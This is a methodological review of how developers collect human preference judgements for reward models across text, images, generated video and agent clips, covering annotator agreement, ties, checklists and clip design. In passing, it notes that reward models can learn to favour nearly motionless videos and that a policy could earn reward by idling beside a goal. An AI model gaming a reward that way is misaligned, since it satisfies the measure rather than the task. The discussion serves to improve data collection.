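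General expertise may not be enough. Members of the same team reviewed 150 votes from the research community and could not judge 17 because they did not know the subject. Hwang and colleagues compared experts who judged questions near their field with experts who judged questions they had written about their own specialities. When an AI judge disagreed with them about relevance, the first group deferred to it more often. But the specialists' verdicts did not match the AI judge's any better overall, perhaps because the specialists had more particular expectations. Collectors should therefore match annotators to topics if they want to catch errors, and recruit ordinary readers if they want to know what such readers like.

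### Repeated items and "cannot tell"

Collectors cannot easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. They suggest repeating a small share of the items instead. Some of the repeats should be reworded as well as shown in reversed order, because a repeat in the same words cannot show whether an annotator's answer depends on the wording.

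The collector's guidelines also need testing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

Annotators also need a way to avoid guessing. The form for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* offered "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option is useful, but it combines "both bad", a judgement of quality that a plain comparison cannot record, with "cannot judge", which means only that the collector should ask someone else. An annotator who does not know whether a slack bowline holds could choose "cannot judge", and the collector could pass the pair to a sailor.

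There is little evidence on how much a "cannot tell" option improves preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" changed the answers greatly, which suggests that many people had been answering without an opinion. The option doesn't help with the dinghy comparison if the annotator never doubts the false claim, so it works best alongside a separate question that makes the annotator check the claim.

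## Collecting judgements of images

People compare two pictures in seconds. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 30 people who each judged 60 pairs. The participants took 11 seconds per pair on average, including reading the prompt, and looked at each picture for about 2.2 seconds. By comparison, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two legal documents. Several pictures also fit on one screen, so an annotator can rank them together, and a ranking of nine pictures gives up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

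Two seconds is too short to check everything in a picture. Ban and colleagues had an AI model break 10,000 detailed prompts into yes/no questions about what the picture should contain, and the average prompt produced 18 questions. An annotator who glances at each picture is also likely to miss defects such as a sixth finger or a wrong shadow. The eye-tracking study does not show how often people miss such defects, because the researchers had removed pairs with severe ones.

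People in that study looked back and forth between the two pictures more often when they were unsure, 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31 when they were confident. The number of switches correctly identified whether an answer was confident 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. The study relied on people's own reports of their confidence, so a collector without an eye tracker can ask people how confident they are.

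### Beauty, defects and fit to the prompt

A "better" image can be more attractive, have fewer defects, or match the prompt more closely. People can reasonably disagree about attractiveness, but they should mostly agree about defects and fit to the prompt once they have looked carefully.

Suppose the prompt is "three small boats in a harbour at sunset". Picture A has a glowing sky but four boats, while picture B has the correct three boats but a dull sky. Ten annotators all find A prettier. Six notice the extra boat, and three of those six think the miscount matters more than the sky.

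| Question | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Which picture is better? | 7 | 3 |
| Which picture looks better? | 10 | 0 |
| Which picture fits the prompt better? | 0 | 10 |

The last row assumes that the question makes everyone count the boats. With the overall question, the reward model learns that A is somewhat better, and a policy trained on many such votes gets little reward for producing the right number of boats. The two separate questions give opposite labels, both unanimous. The developer still has to decide how to weight them, but can now choose the weights deliberately.

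Ban and colleagues tested both kinds of reward by training the same image generator on each. An AI judge preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 50.7% of the time when the reward came only from users' overall votes, and 36.6% when it came only from the yes/no questions about the prompt. Using both rewards raised the figure to 58.9%, so neither was a good substitute for the other.

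Two images can also tie on an overall score when each is better in a different respect. For *EditReward* (2025), experts rated edited images from 1 to 4 on how well they followed the instruction and, separately, on visual quality. An edit that scores 4 and 2 ties with one that scores 2 and 4. The researchers turned each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, these examples pull the two edits' overall rewards together, so a developer who wants to keep the difference also has to train on the separate ratings.

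Even a single annotator's standard can change over time. An annotator for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rated some images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, and most changes were one point. The researchers attribute the changes to the annotator becoming more sensitive to errors in how the images represented their subjects. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three ratings of the same image on a five-point scale were identical for about 25% of samples and within one point of each other for about 85%.

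### How developers built the main datasets

Two early collections took opposite approaches to choosing judges. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) hired annotators through a professional company, tested them against the researchers' own answers and gave them written rules. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) used a public web app where people generated pictures from their own prompts and picked the one they preferred. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) later assembled HPDv3, a dataset with many annotators for each pair of images.

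Some newer projects put more work into handling disagreements between annotators. *TIT-Score* (2025) describes LPG-Bench, a collection of images made from long prompts. For *EditScore* (2025), two annotators discussed each ranking of edited images as they made it. *CropReward* (2026), on photo cropping, used votes from five AI models to predict which pairs would be hard and assigned more annotators to those pairs. The annotators did not see the votes.

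| Dataset | Who judged | Form of answer | People per item | Agreement | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | Ratings from 1 to 7, then a ranking with ties | Apparently one, plus an inspector | 65.3% between annotators | Another annotator redoes answers the inspector rejects |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users, on their own prompts | Comparison with ties | One | 68.0% between outsiders and users | Ties stay in training |
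| HPDv3 | Annotators who passed a test | Comparison | 9 to 19 | 76.5% on average | Training leaves them out |
| LPG-Bench | Trained annotators | Comparison with ties | 15 | – | An expert panel votes |
| EditScore | Annotators in twos | Ranking with ties | 2 | 97% with the expert pool's majority | The two discuss until they agree |
| CropReward | Graduate students in image aesthetics | Comparison | 2, 4 or 6 | – | One more person reviews, then the majority decides |

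The agreement figures measure different things, so the column is not a ranking. In ImageReward, two annotators with the same training agreed 65.3% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only a little more often, 71.2% of the time. Annotators had to rank an image without malformed objects above one that fits the prompt, unless the second image fits clearly better and has only slight faults. They can follow this rule and still disagree about what counts as "clearly" better.

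Pick-a-Pic's 68.0% is the score that the researchers' friends and colleagues got when they tried to predict what users had chosen. They earned half a point when either their prediction or the user's answer, but not both, was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8% under this rule, so they did only moderately better than chance. Kirstain and colleagues point out that the prompt may not fully express what the user has in mind. Individual taste presumably matters too. Because the dataset records who made each choice, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit a separate reward to each of the dataset's 631 most active users.

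The HPDv3 entry test required annotators to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone with an 80% chance of matching the artists on any pair would pass about 63% of the time, and someone with a 70% chance would pass about 24% of the time. Like OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, the test favours people who share the testers' standards. Ma and colleagues compare their 76.5% agreement with 59.9% for an earlier dataset, HPDv2, and attribute the difference to better dataset construction, but easier pairs could explain part of it. HPDv3 adds high-quality photographs and the output of newer generators, and *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which introduced HPDv2, reports higher agreement when pictures come from generators of very different quality.

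The rule for pooling votes can matter as much as the votes themselves. In LPG-Bench, if there is no strong consensus, a picture wins when at least eight of the 15 annotators express a preference and three-quarters of those prefer it. A picture can therefore win with six votes, against two for the other picture and seven ties, and the reward model receives the same label as it would for a unanimous vote.

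Ties complicate comparisons between projects, as they do for text. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs. When two of them both picked a winner, they agreed 83.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49 when ties were counted as a third answer.

### What discarding disputed pairs does

Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%, although elsewhere their paper gives the threshold as 90%. If "confidence" means the share of annotators who chose the same picture, the 95% threshold requires a unanimous vote, since even 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%.

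Discarding disputed pairs removes many mistakes, but it also changes what the reward model can learn. If 12 of 15 people prefer image A to image B, training on the 80% vote share gives the Bradley–Terry model a target reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A unanimous vote shows only which image should score higher, so a training set of unanimous pairs has no information about which images should have similar scores. This matters because a policy in training usually produces several similar images for one prompt, and the reward model has to score them.

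Discarding these pairs also biases the sample, leaving the model mostly large and obvious differences to learn from. It would remove the boats, at 7 votes to 3, and other pairs in which the prettier picture has a fault that only some people notice. It would also remove pairs that split people by taste.

Test scores rise when researchers discard disputed items, even if the model has not changed. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two annotators agreed on 247 of 350 pairs. An automatic judge matched a single annotator 74.8% of the time, and matched both 82.4% of the time on pairs where they agreed and the judge also found a difference. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) also found higher accuracy after leaving out pairs that a user had scored almost equally. Such figures are useful for clear preferences, but researchers should report how many pairs they left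 out.

Developers can keep disputed pairs in the training data. Kirstain and colleagues gave each picture in a tie a target probability of 0.5, so the loss was lowest when the two scores were equal. Ma and colleagues had their reward model predict a range for each score instead of a single number, to allow for uncertain labels. With the same training data, this raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3, whose labels were more consistent.

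Random mistakes alone may not justify discarding much data. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports only a small loss when the researchers reversed 10% of the preference outcomes at random during training. Ban and colleagues relied on individual users' votes, yet more votes produced better generators. The AI judge preferred the trained generator to the original 53.7% of the time with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. Neither result is much evidence about mistakes that most annotators share, such as overlooking the fourth boat.

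### Checklists of yes/no questions

A checklist makes annotators look at one quality at a time. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, used 61 yes/no questions for images and 64 for videos. The image questions cover composition, quality, realism, safety and fit to the prompt. The video questions also cover stability, movement, physics and whether objects keep their shape.

The tables in *VisionReward* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, show that annotators picked an option on a graded scale, which the researchers converted into answers to these questions, rather than answering each question separately. For hands, the options run from "perfect" through "minor errors" to "serious errors", with a separate option for no hands. A picture with minor errors gets a "no" for whether the hands are perfect and for whether they are essentially correct, but a "yes" for avoiding obvious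 errors and for avoiding serious ones. The hand questions apply only to pictures that contain hands.

The paper reports 5 million yes/no annotations for 48,000 images and 33,000 videos. People rated each image on 17 graded scales and each video on 20, which comes to about 1.5 million choices. For images, a separate AI model scores how well each one fits its prompt.

The researchers trained a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, to answer the questions for new images or videos. The reward is a weighted sum of its answers:

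$$R = \sum_{i} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and $w_i$ is the question's weight. To find the weights, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to people's overall comparisons of about 44,000 pairs of images and 1,795 pairs of videos. They set negative weights to zero, because every "yes" is supposed to be an improvement and the negative values came from overlap between the questions.

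Suppose a model gives beautiful colours a weight of 1.2, a clear image 0.5 and hands without obvious errors 0.8 (these weights are invented). A clear, colourful picture with bad hands scores 1.7, and a clear, plain one with good hands scores 1.3. The model then predicts that people will prefer the picture with bad hands 60% of the time. The developer can see that this is because colour has more weight than hands, which an ordinary reward model would not show.

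After training with more than ten examples for each judgement, annotators gave consistent yes/no answers 89.29% of the time for images and 89.33% for videos. These figures overstate reliability, because two people who are one step apart on a five-point scale still agree on three of its four yes/no questions. Agreement of 89% therefore fits an average difference of about 0.4 of a step, which could mean that people chose neighbouring options on more than 40% of the scales. Most images also fell in the middle of most scales, so chance agreement was probably high. If 90% of the answers to a question were the same, 89% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.4.

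For images, the checklist did not clearly predict preferences better than one overall score. It was right for 81.7% of HPDv2's test pairs, compared with 83.5% for the best ordinary reward model. On the researchers' own test set, excluding ties, it scored 59.5% against 57.6%. Its advantage was much larger for their six-second videos, at 72.1% against 62.5%.

A fixed sum also loses information. It applies the same weights to every prompt, so an image scores higher for colours that are not dark even if the user asked for a night scene. A high score for beauty can offset any defect. The weights represent average taste, and a fault that is not on the list does not affect the sum. None of the image questions that annotators answered covers the number of objects, so only the separate prompt-fit score could reflect the fourth boat.

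Xu, Huang and colleagues trained generators only on pairs in which the winner was at least as good as the loser in every category, so that strength in one category could not make up for weakness in another. In a test on video, this rule raised the score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.766, while training on the total score lowered it to 1.697. These scores come from VisionReward itself, so they do not show whether viewers would notice the difference.

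### Checking a description against a picture

To judge whether an image fits its prompt, the annotator has to read the description, work out what it requires and search the picture for each thing. The task also depends on whether the AI system produced the text or the image. If it wrote a caption for a photograph, the annotator looks for false statements and can usually forgive omissions. If it generated a picture from a prompt, the annotator looks for missing objects and has to decide whether additions matter.

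Whether an image may include things the prompt didn't mention depends on what the user meant. Ban and colleagues treat "cat in red moccasins" as an open prompt, so a garden behind the cat is fine, but they treat "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" as a strict specification. An AI classifier that sorted prompts into strict, neutral and open matched two researchers' verdict on 77.8% of 400 prompts. Guidelines should therefore tell annotators how to judge additions that the prompt didn't request.

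Telling annotators to ignore beauty helps define the task, but they still disagree. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators judged only which of two pictures matched the prompt. One picture was correct, and the other was more typical but wrong. Kappa averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 across pairs of annotators.

A narrower task is to give a pass/fail label for one written requirement, as five annotators did for each item in a check for *Pref-GRPO*. For the harbour picture, an annotator would first decide whether there are boats and then whether there are exactly three. Ban and colleagues order their questions this way, so a picture without boats automatically fails every question about them. Answering 18 such questions takes far longer than picking a favourite, so a collector may want people to check only the most important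 requirements. An annotator who finds a fault can also mark where it is.

### Screens and the order of images

Annotators can judge only the details that their screen shows. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a 24-inch monitor 1,920 pixels wide, about 60 cm from the viewer. Two pictures, each 1,024 pixels wide, would not fit side by side on it at full size, and a phone would shrink them much further. Collectors should let people zoom in, require a minimum screen size when small defects matter, and record the size at which each picture appeared. Differences in brightness and colour between screens may also affect judgements of beauty.

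The reward model may receive less detail than the annotator saw. Ma and colleagues shrank each picture to fit within 448 by 448 pixels for training, keeping its proportions. A finger 20 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture is then about 9 pixels wide, so the model may be unable to learn from a defect that annotators saw clearly.

Collectors should randomise which picture appears on the left, separately for each annotator. Among the experts who compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the share of wins for painting A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, which may reflect a habit of favouring one position. The Pick-a-Pic app kept the winning picture on screen and replaced only the loser, so users compared a picture they had already chosen with a new one. Some may have stayed with their earlier choice out of habit, and others may have favoured the new picture because it was new.

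## Collecting judgements of generated video

If the rope in a ten-second clip of a bowline being tied slides through itself over three of the clip's 240 frames, the fault lasts an eighth of a second, and an annotator looking at the background will miss it. Pausing the clip may not help, because the fault is in how the rope moves between frames, and the rope can look normal in each one.

Good-looking frames can hide bad motion or wrong content. In *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (2026), people judged which of two videos made from the same prompt was more factual and which was more helpful. An automatic score for image quality matched their choices only 38.9% of the time, and one for smoothness of motion 39.8%, both below the 50% expected by chance. In *WorldMark*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten interactive generators, which produce video in response to commands such as "move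 forward". In realistic first-person scenes, the generator with the best automatic score for how its frames looked had the worst score for moving in the commanded direction.

Annotators who watch two videos side by side miss part of one whenever they look at the other. Playing the videos in turn avoids this but relies on their memory of the first, so the collector should randomise which one plays first.

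Watching a clip also takes a fixed amount of time. Labelling a ten-second clip pass or fail takes 10 seconds of viewing, or 20 with a replay. Comparing two such clips, with one replay of each, takes 40 seconds, the same as labelling both with a replay. Comparing every pair in a larger set takes longer because raters watch each clip again for every pair it belongs to. Labelling ten clips with a replay takes 3 minutes 20 seconds, while comparing all 45 pairs takes 30 minutes.

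Liu and colleagues made 108,000 videos for *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* and used each one in about 3.4 pairs on average. The clips were 3 to 6 seconds long, so watching every video once would take about 140 hours, and watching every pair once would take about 500. Three people judged each pair, which brings the total to roughly 1,500 hours of viewing, not counting replays.

### How recent projects asked

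Liu and colleagues' annotation guidelines separate qualities visible in a still frame from those visible only in motion. Visual quality covers clarity, detail and whether the picture makes sense. Motion quality covers continuity between frames, physical plausibility, stiffness and the amount of movement. The amount matters because a nearly still clip has few motion faults, so a reward model can learn to favour such clips. Fit to the prompt includes any actions and camera movements the prompt describes. When the three annotators disagreed, a reviewer decided.

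The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5, which let the researchers train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. The table shows how often each model picked the video that people preferred, leaving out ties.

| Quality | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| Motion quality | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Fit to the prompt | 71.0% | 71.6% |

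Liu and colleagues suggest that people can see small differences between two videos even when they would give both the same score. But the test answers were also comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on comparisons. With tied pairs included, the model trained on ratings was slightly ahead on motion, at 61.2% against 59.4%. The table is consistent with the higher agreement that Lian and colleagues found on pass/fail labels, since asking for a score out of five is much vaguer than asking for a pass or fail.

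Ratings of video can be very unreliable. For *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 20 people rated 33,600 clips of 1 to 3 seconds as bad, average or good on five qualities. Each person rated between 1,000 and 2,000 clips, so most clips apparently had only one rater, and the evidence on agreement comes from two earlier trials. The paper describes the agreement scores (kappa and alpha) as around 0.4 or 0.5, which roughly fits the first trial, of 30 videos, but not the second, of 100.

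| Quality | Kappa, first trial | Kappa, second trial | Matching scores, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.37 | 0.09 | 78.7% |
| Consistency over time | 0.41 | 0.56 | 69.9% |
| Amount of movement | 0.41 | 0.57 | 91.3% |
| Fit to the prompt | 0.49 | 0.13 | 57.0% |
| Factual consistency | 0.27 | −0.09 | 72.7% |

The low kappas in the second trial probably have different causes. For visual quality and factual consistency, more than 70% of scores matched, so the kappas are probably low because almost every video got the same score. Chance agreement for visual quality must have been at least 0.77, about the level expected if nearly nine in ten scores were identical. For fit to the prompt, only 57% of scores matched, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement between raters. Lian and colleagues blamed unclear boundaries between scores, which seems a better explanation for fit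 to the prompt than for the other two measures.

Scores in the full collection were spread more evenly, except those for the amount of movement, so agreement between raters may have been better than in the second trial. This cannot be checked because each clip had only one rater.

*VideoScore2* (2025) reports alphas between 0.78 and 0.92 in two trials of 30 videos. Its 15 annotators rated each quality from 1 to 5 and wrote a short comment with each score, for example that two of the actions in the prompt were missing. Having to name a fault may have made them look more carefully. But the raters for VideoScore also had checklists and practice rounds, and alpha can count close ratings on a five-point scale as partial agreement, so it is unclear how much the comments contributed.

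*WorldReasonBench* sent a video to more annotators if two ratings differed by more than one point or if three ratings spanned more than two points. Each disputed video received at least four ratings. Alpha for the combined score was then 0.74. This figure probably overstates how well two people would agree on a first rating, because the disputed videos had received extra ratings and the score combines three qualities.

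In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided ten annotators into two groups, which separately rated generated driving videos from 1 to 10. When the groups disagreed, the video was evaluated again. An annotation took 2 minutes 8 seconds on average, and the whole collection took more than 930 hours. At that average, the 26,808 records would take 953 hours, so an "annotation" here must mean a single score with a short written reason, for one quality of one video.

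Annotators presumably spent part of that time on the display, which showed three synchronised views of the same scene beside each video. These marked the types of object, their depth and their outlines as 3D boxes. A depth map could reveal that a parked car is slowly changing shape, which is hard to see in ordinary footage. The generators' average scores were mostly between 2 and 3 out of 10, so the two groups may often have given similar scores by chance.

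### Narrow questions and ties

Xu, Lin and colleagues asked people about one narrow property at a time, for example "Which video starts the new motion sooner?" Forty annotators each compared 20 pairs for each of ten measures, and could answer that it was hard to choose. The aim was to check the automatic measures, so the researchers used only pairs that the measure in question placed more than 10 points apart out of 100. When people expressed a preference, it matched the measure 85.1% of the time on average. Four of the ten show the range:

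| What people judged | Hard to choose | Preferences that matched the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a place looks the same when the camera returns | 8.8% | 93.3% |
| Steadiness when moving forward, back or sideways | 6.8% | 88.7% |
| Steadiness when turning | 15.9% | 79.1% |
| Absence of drift or turning while moving | 14.8% | 79.4% |

Across all ten automatic measures, the more often people answered with a tie, the less their remaining answers agreed with the measure (a correlation of −0.76). A high rate of ties in a pilot may therefore be a sign that the non-tied answers are less reliable too. However, the correlation is based on only ten points, and people might have agreed with one another that the measure was wrong.

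Xu, Lin and colleagues could not calculate Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among annotators, because their records contained only each annotator's totals. Anyone collecting judgements should store each answer with the annotator, the pair of clips and the order in which the clips appeared.

They also left out a measure of whether a scene's geometry stays consistent throughout a video, because they considered this impossible to judge by eye. Liang and colleagues did ask people about a similar property, but gave them the depth maps and boxes to help.

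### When a still picture is enough

Collecting feedback on video would be much cheaper if annotators could judge a video from a picture. Liu, Tan and Duarte (2026) tested this in *Sidewalk Moments* with 61 YouTube videos of city walks. They cut the videos into ten-second clips and used YouTube's record of which moments viewers replayed most. Crowd workers then saw two moments from the same walk, one replayed clearly more than the other, and picked the more engaging one.

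In one task, the workers watched the clips. In another, they saw an average of ten frames taken a second apart and one ordinary frame for each clip. In a third, they read keywords.

| What workers saw | Picked the more replayed moment | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged image and one frame | 86.4% | About 30 seconds |
| Ten-second clip | 85.7% | About 1 minute |
| Keywords | 65.1% | 10 to 30 seconds |

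Each task had about 300 answers, so the gap between the image and the clip is uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way, and the clip could still be slightly better. But the image evidently preserves most of what people need to answer this question, and it takes half the time.

That makes sense for general appeal, because the things that make a street attractive, such as trees, buildings and light, mostly stay in view for the whole ten seconds and so remain visible in the averaged image. The same method would fail for motion, because the order of the frames doesn't affect their average. A clip of someone tying a bowline could give the same averaged image as the clip played backwards, which shows the knot coming undone.

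Brief faults would also have little effect on the average. If a rope passes through itself for an eighth of a second, sampling one frame a second has about a one-in-eight chance of catching it, and that frame makes up only a tenth of the average. The study could not have tested physics anyway, because real streets contain no impossible movements.

Its computer models give some further evidence that motion matters in certain scenes. For 463 clips, the models predicted replays correctly from the averaged images but not from the video. The reverse was true for 182 clips, which changed more from frame to frame and were more often associated with words such as "crowd" and "vendor". Liu, Tan and Duarte treat this analysis as exploratory, and it concerns what models can predict rather than what people can see.

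The keyword result doesn't show how well people judge text, because the workers judged each video from a crude summary in which an AI model listed five nouns for each frame. Someone judging written instructions for a bowline reads the output itself, including every step and mistake. The task also had an odd rule that counted answers given in under 30 seconds as too fast, even though most people were expected to need less time than that.

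Raters can answer some questions about change over time from still frames, if the collector knows which moments to show. Xu, Lin and colleagues asked raters whether a place looked the same after the camera had turned away and come back, and showed them matched frames from before and after instead of the video. This question had the highest agreement of the ten they asked, perhaps because raters didn't have to find the right moments or remember them.

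### Clip length and playback

A clip has to be long enough for the fault to appear. The 1-to-3-second clips in VideoScore can show flicker, but they are hardly long enough to show whether someone finishes tying a knot. Liu and colleagues argue that reward models trained on short clips from early generators can miss movement over longer periods while penalizing glitches that newer generators mostly no longer produce. Longer clips take more time to watch and give raters more to remember, so a collector who only wants to detect flicker has little reason to use them.

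Replay lets annotators check something they half noticed. Liu, Tan and Duarte required workers to watch both clips in full and allowed replays. Xu, Lin and colleagues let people drag back and forth through the clips, and 200 judgements took about 40 minutes, or 12 seconds each. Most clips lasted 20 or 40 seconds, and even playing both clips of every pair at once would have taken about 60 minutes at normal speed, so the annotators must have skipped some footage. That was apparently enough to find clear differences in steadiness or direction. For faults that could occur anywhere in a clip, it seems safer to require one full viewing before people can skip.

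Slow motion makes brief faults easier to notice, since a fault that lasts an eighth of a second lasts half a second at quarter speed. But it also changes how heavy, stiff or natural the movement looks, so annotators should probably judge those qualities at normal speed and use slow motion to check for a suspected fault.

Slow motion cannot restore frames that the collector has removed. He et al. converted every clip to 8 frames a second so that differences in frame rate between generators would not affect the ratings. Converting a clip from 24 frames a second to 8 removes two of every three frames, so a fault confined to one frame has only a one-in-three chance of remaining. For some generators, the researchers instead added artificial frames, which could hide a jerky movement or create a new blur. A collector who wants to measure the quality of motion should show raters the frames that the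 generator produced.

Playing two clips in sync halves the viewing time and suits questions where both clips follow the same timeline. In WorldMark's test of response time, the command changed halfway through both videos, so annotators watching them together could see which responded first. Two clips of a bowline being tied may reach the same step at different moments, so an annotator would have to follow two separate sequences at once. Playing those clips one after the other, with replays, is probably better.

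Asking one question per viewing keeps the annotator's attention on one thing, but it takes longer. If annotators watch a pair of ten-second clips twice for each of three questions, they spend two minutes viewing instead of the 40 seconds needed to answer all three together. For the collection by Liu and colleagues, three separate viewings would have raised the minimum time from about 1,500 hours to 4,500. A quicker compromise is to show all the questions before the clips start, so that annotators at least know what to look for.

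The order of the questions may matter too. Liu and colleagues noticed that a reward model could score the same video's visual quality differently when the prompt changed. They changed the model so that it scored visual quality and motion before it read the prompt. Its accuracy on motion rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, with little change on the other two qualities. This result may not carry over to human annotators, but a collector could test the same order by revealing the prompt only for the last question.

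Annotators need subject knowledge to answer some questions about a video. Someone who has never tied a bowline cannot tell whether a smooth, realistic clip shows the right knot. *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* gave annotators links to reference videos, allowed them to search online, and collected their preferences for factuality and helpfulness separately.

A long video can be split into overlapping clips. In the street-scene study, a new ten-second clip began every five seconds, so any event shorter than five seconds appeared whole in at least one clip. Split this way, a one-minute video becomes 11 clips, which take 110 seconds to watch instead of 60.

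Splitting a long video hides faults that appear only across distant moments, such as a coat that changes colour between the start and end. These seem to be the faults that grow with length. When WorldMark's videos of realistic first-person scenes went from 20 to 60 seconds, the average automatic score for consistency between neighbouring moments fell by 5.4%, while the score for consistent geometry across the whole video fell by 35%. A collector who splits long videos should also ask about the whole video, or show annotators frames from far apart and ask whether they match.

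## Collecting judgements of an agent's behaviour from video clips

Annotators judge a generated video as the product itself, but a video of an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game player, is only evidence of how well the agent acted. The policy chooses actions, a simulator or camera shows the results, and the annotator has to infer from the images whether the choices were good. The images can be flawless even when the robot walks the wrong way. The clip may also leave out relevant information, such as events off screen, forces that no camera records, or the later benefits of a move that looked wasteful.

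People still find many of these tasks easier to judge than to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the work that popularised RLHF, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They used 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. Few people could have demonstrated a backflip by controlling the robot's joints.

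### Short clips, compared quickly

For most of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of 1- to 2-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. Contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Each comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds on average, and a whole task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers treated a tie as an even split and left "can't tell" answers out of the training data.

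Their reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the scores are added up before they enter the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(A_t) - \sum_t r(B_t)\Big)$$

An Atari clip had 25 time steps, and the annotator's single answer does not show which steps influenced the choice. The model can only infer this from many comparisons. The researchers also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, however different the clips are, so the predicted chance that an annotator chooses the better clip never rises above 95%.

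Longer clips helped train the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Annotators needed some time to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was still roughly proportional to length. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons, presumably because a still picture does not show how fast a robot is moving. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

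To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also trained agents on synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only about as well as a synthetic set with 40% fewer labels. The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single training run, though, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

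Human labels did better than synthetic ones in two cases. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely earns points, but annotators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. For a four-legged robot, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this turned out to be a useful hint.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers used only labels from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the same volley could go on indefinitely. The labels were synthetic and contained no mistakes, but they did not cover the behaviour that the agent produced later in training. A collector should therefore keep some of the annotation budget for clips of the improved agent.

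### Reward so far or a better position

For both kinds of task, the contractors were told to pick the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what they saw in the clip. For the games, they were also told that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation. This matches the formula, which sums only the reward inside the clip. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call that sum the partial return. The Enduro annotators seem to have judged something other than the partial return, since they rewarded progress that had not yet earned any points.

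Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Suppose two clips start from the same square, six moves from the goal, and each lasts three moves. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it drives straight towards the goal and picks up none.

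| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Best reward still available | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Reward in the clip plus best reward to come | 40 | 44 |

By partial return, clip A is better by 2 points, so the formula predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. The other account says that people judge how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done, which is its regret:

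$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can still earn from situation $s$. From the starting square, that is 50 − 6 = 44. Clip B has a regret of 0 and clip A a regret of 4, so this account predicts that people will choose clip B 98% of the time.

The wrong assumption about how people choose can distort the learned reward. If people choose clip B because of the agent's position and the developer fits partial return, training attributes the choice to what happens inside the clips. The reward model may learn that coins are bad, or that squares near the goal are valuable in themselves. In the second case, a policy could earn reward by waiting beside the goal.

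This form of the regret formula applies when moves have predictable results. When chance plays a part, a good decision can end badly, so the researchers distinguish judging the decision from judging where the agent ended up. In one version of their game, tunnels send the vehicle to a random exit, and at one exit it hits a sheep and loses 50 points. Someone who judges results will mark down a vehicle that hits the sheep, even if entering the tunnel was a sensible risk.

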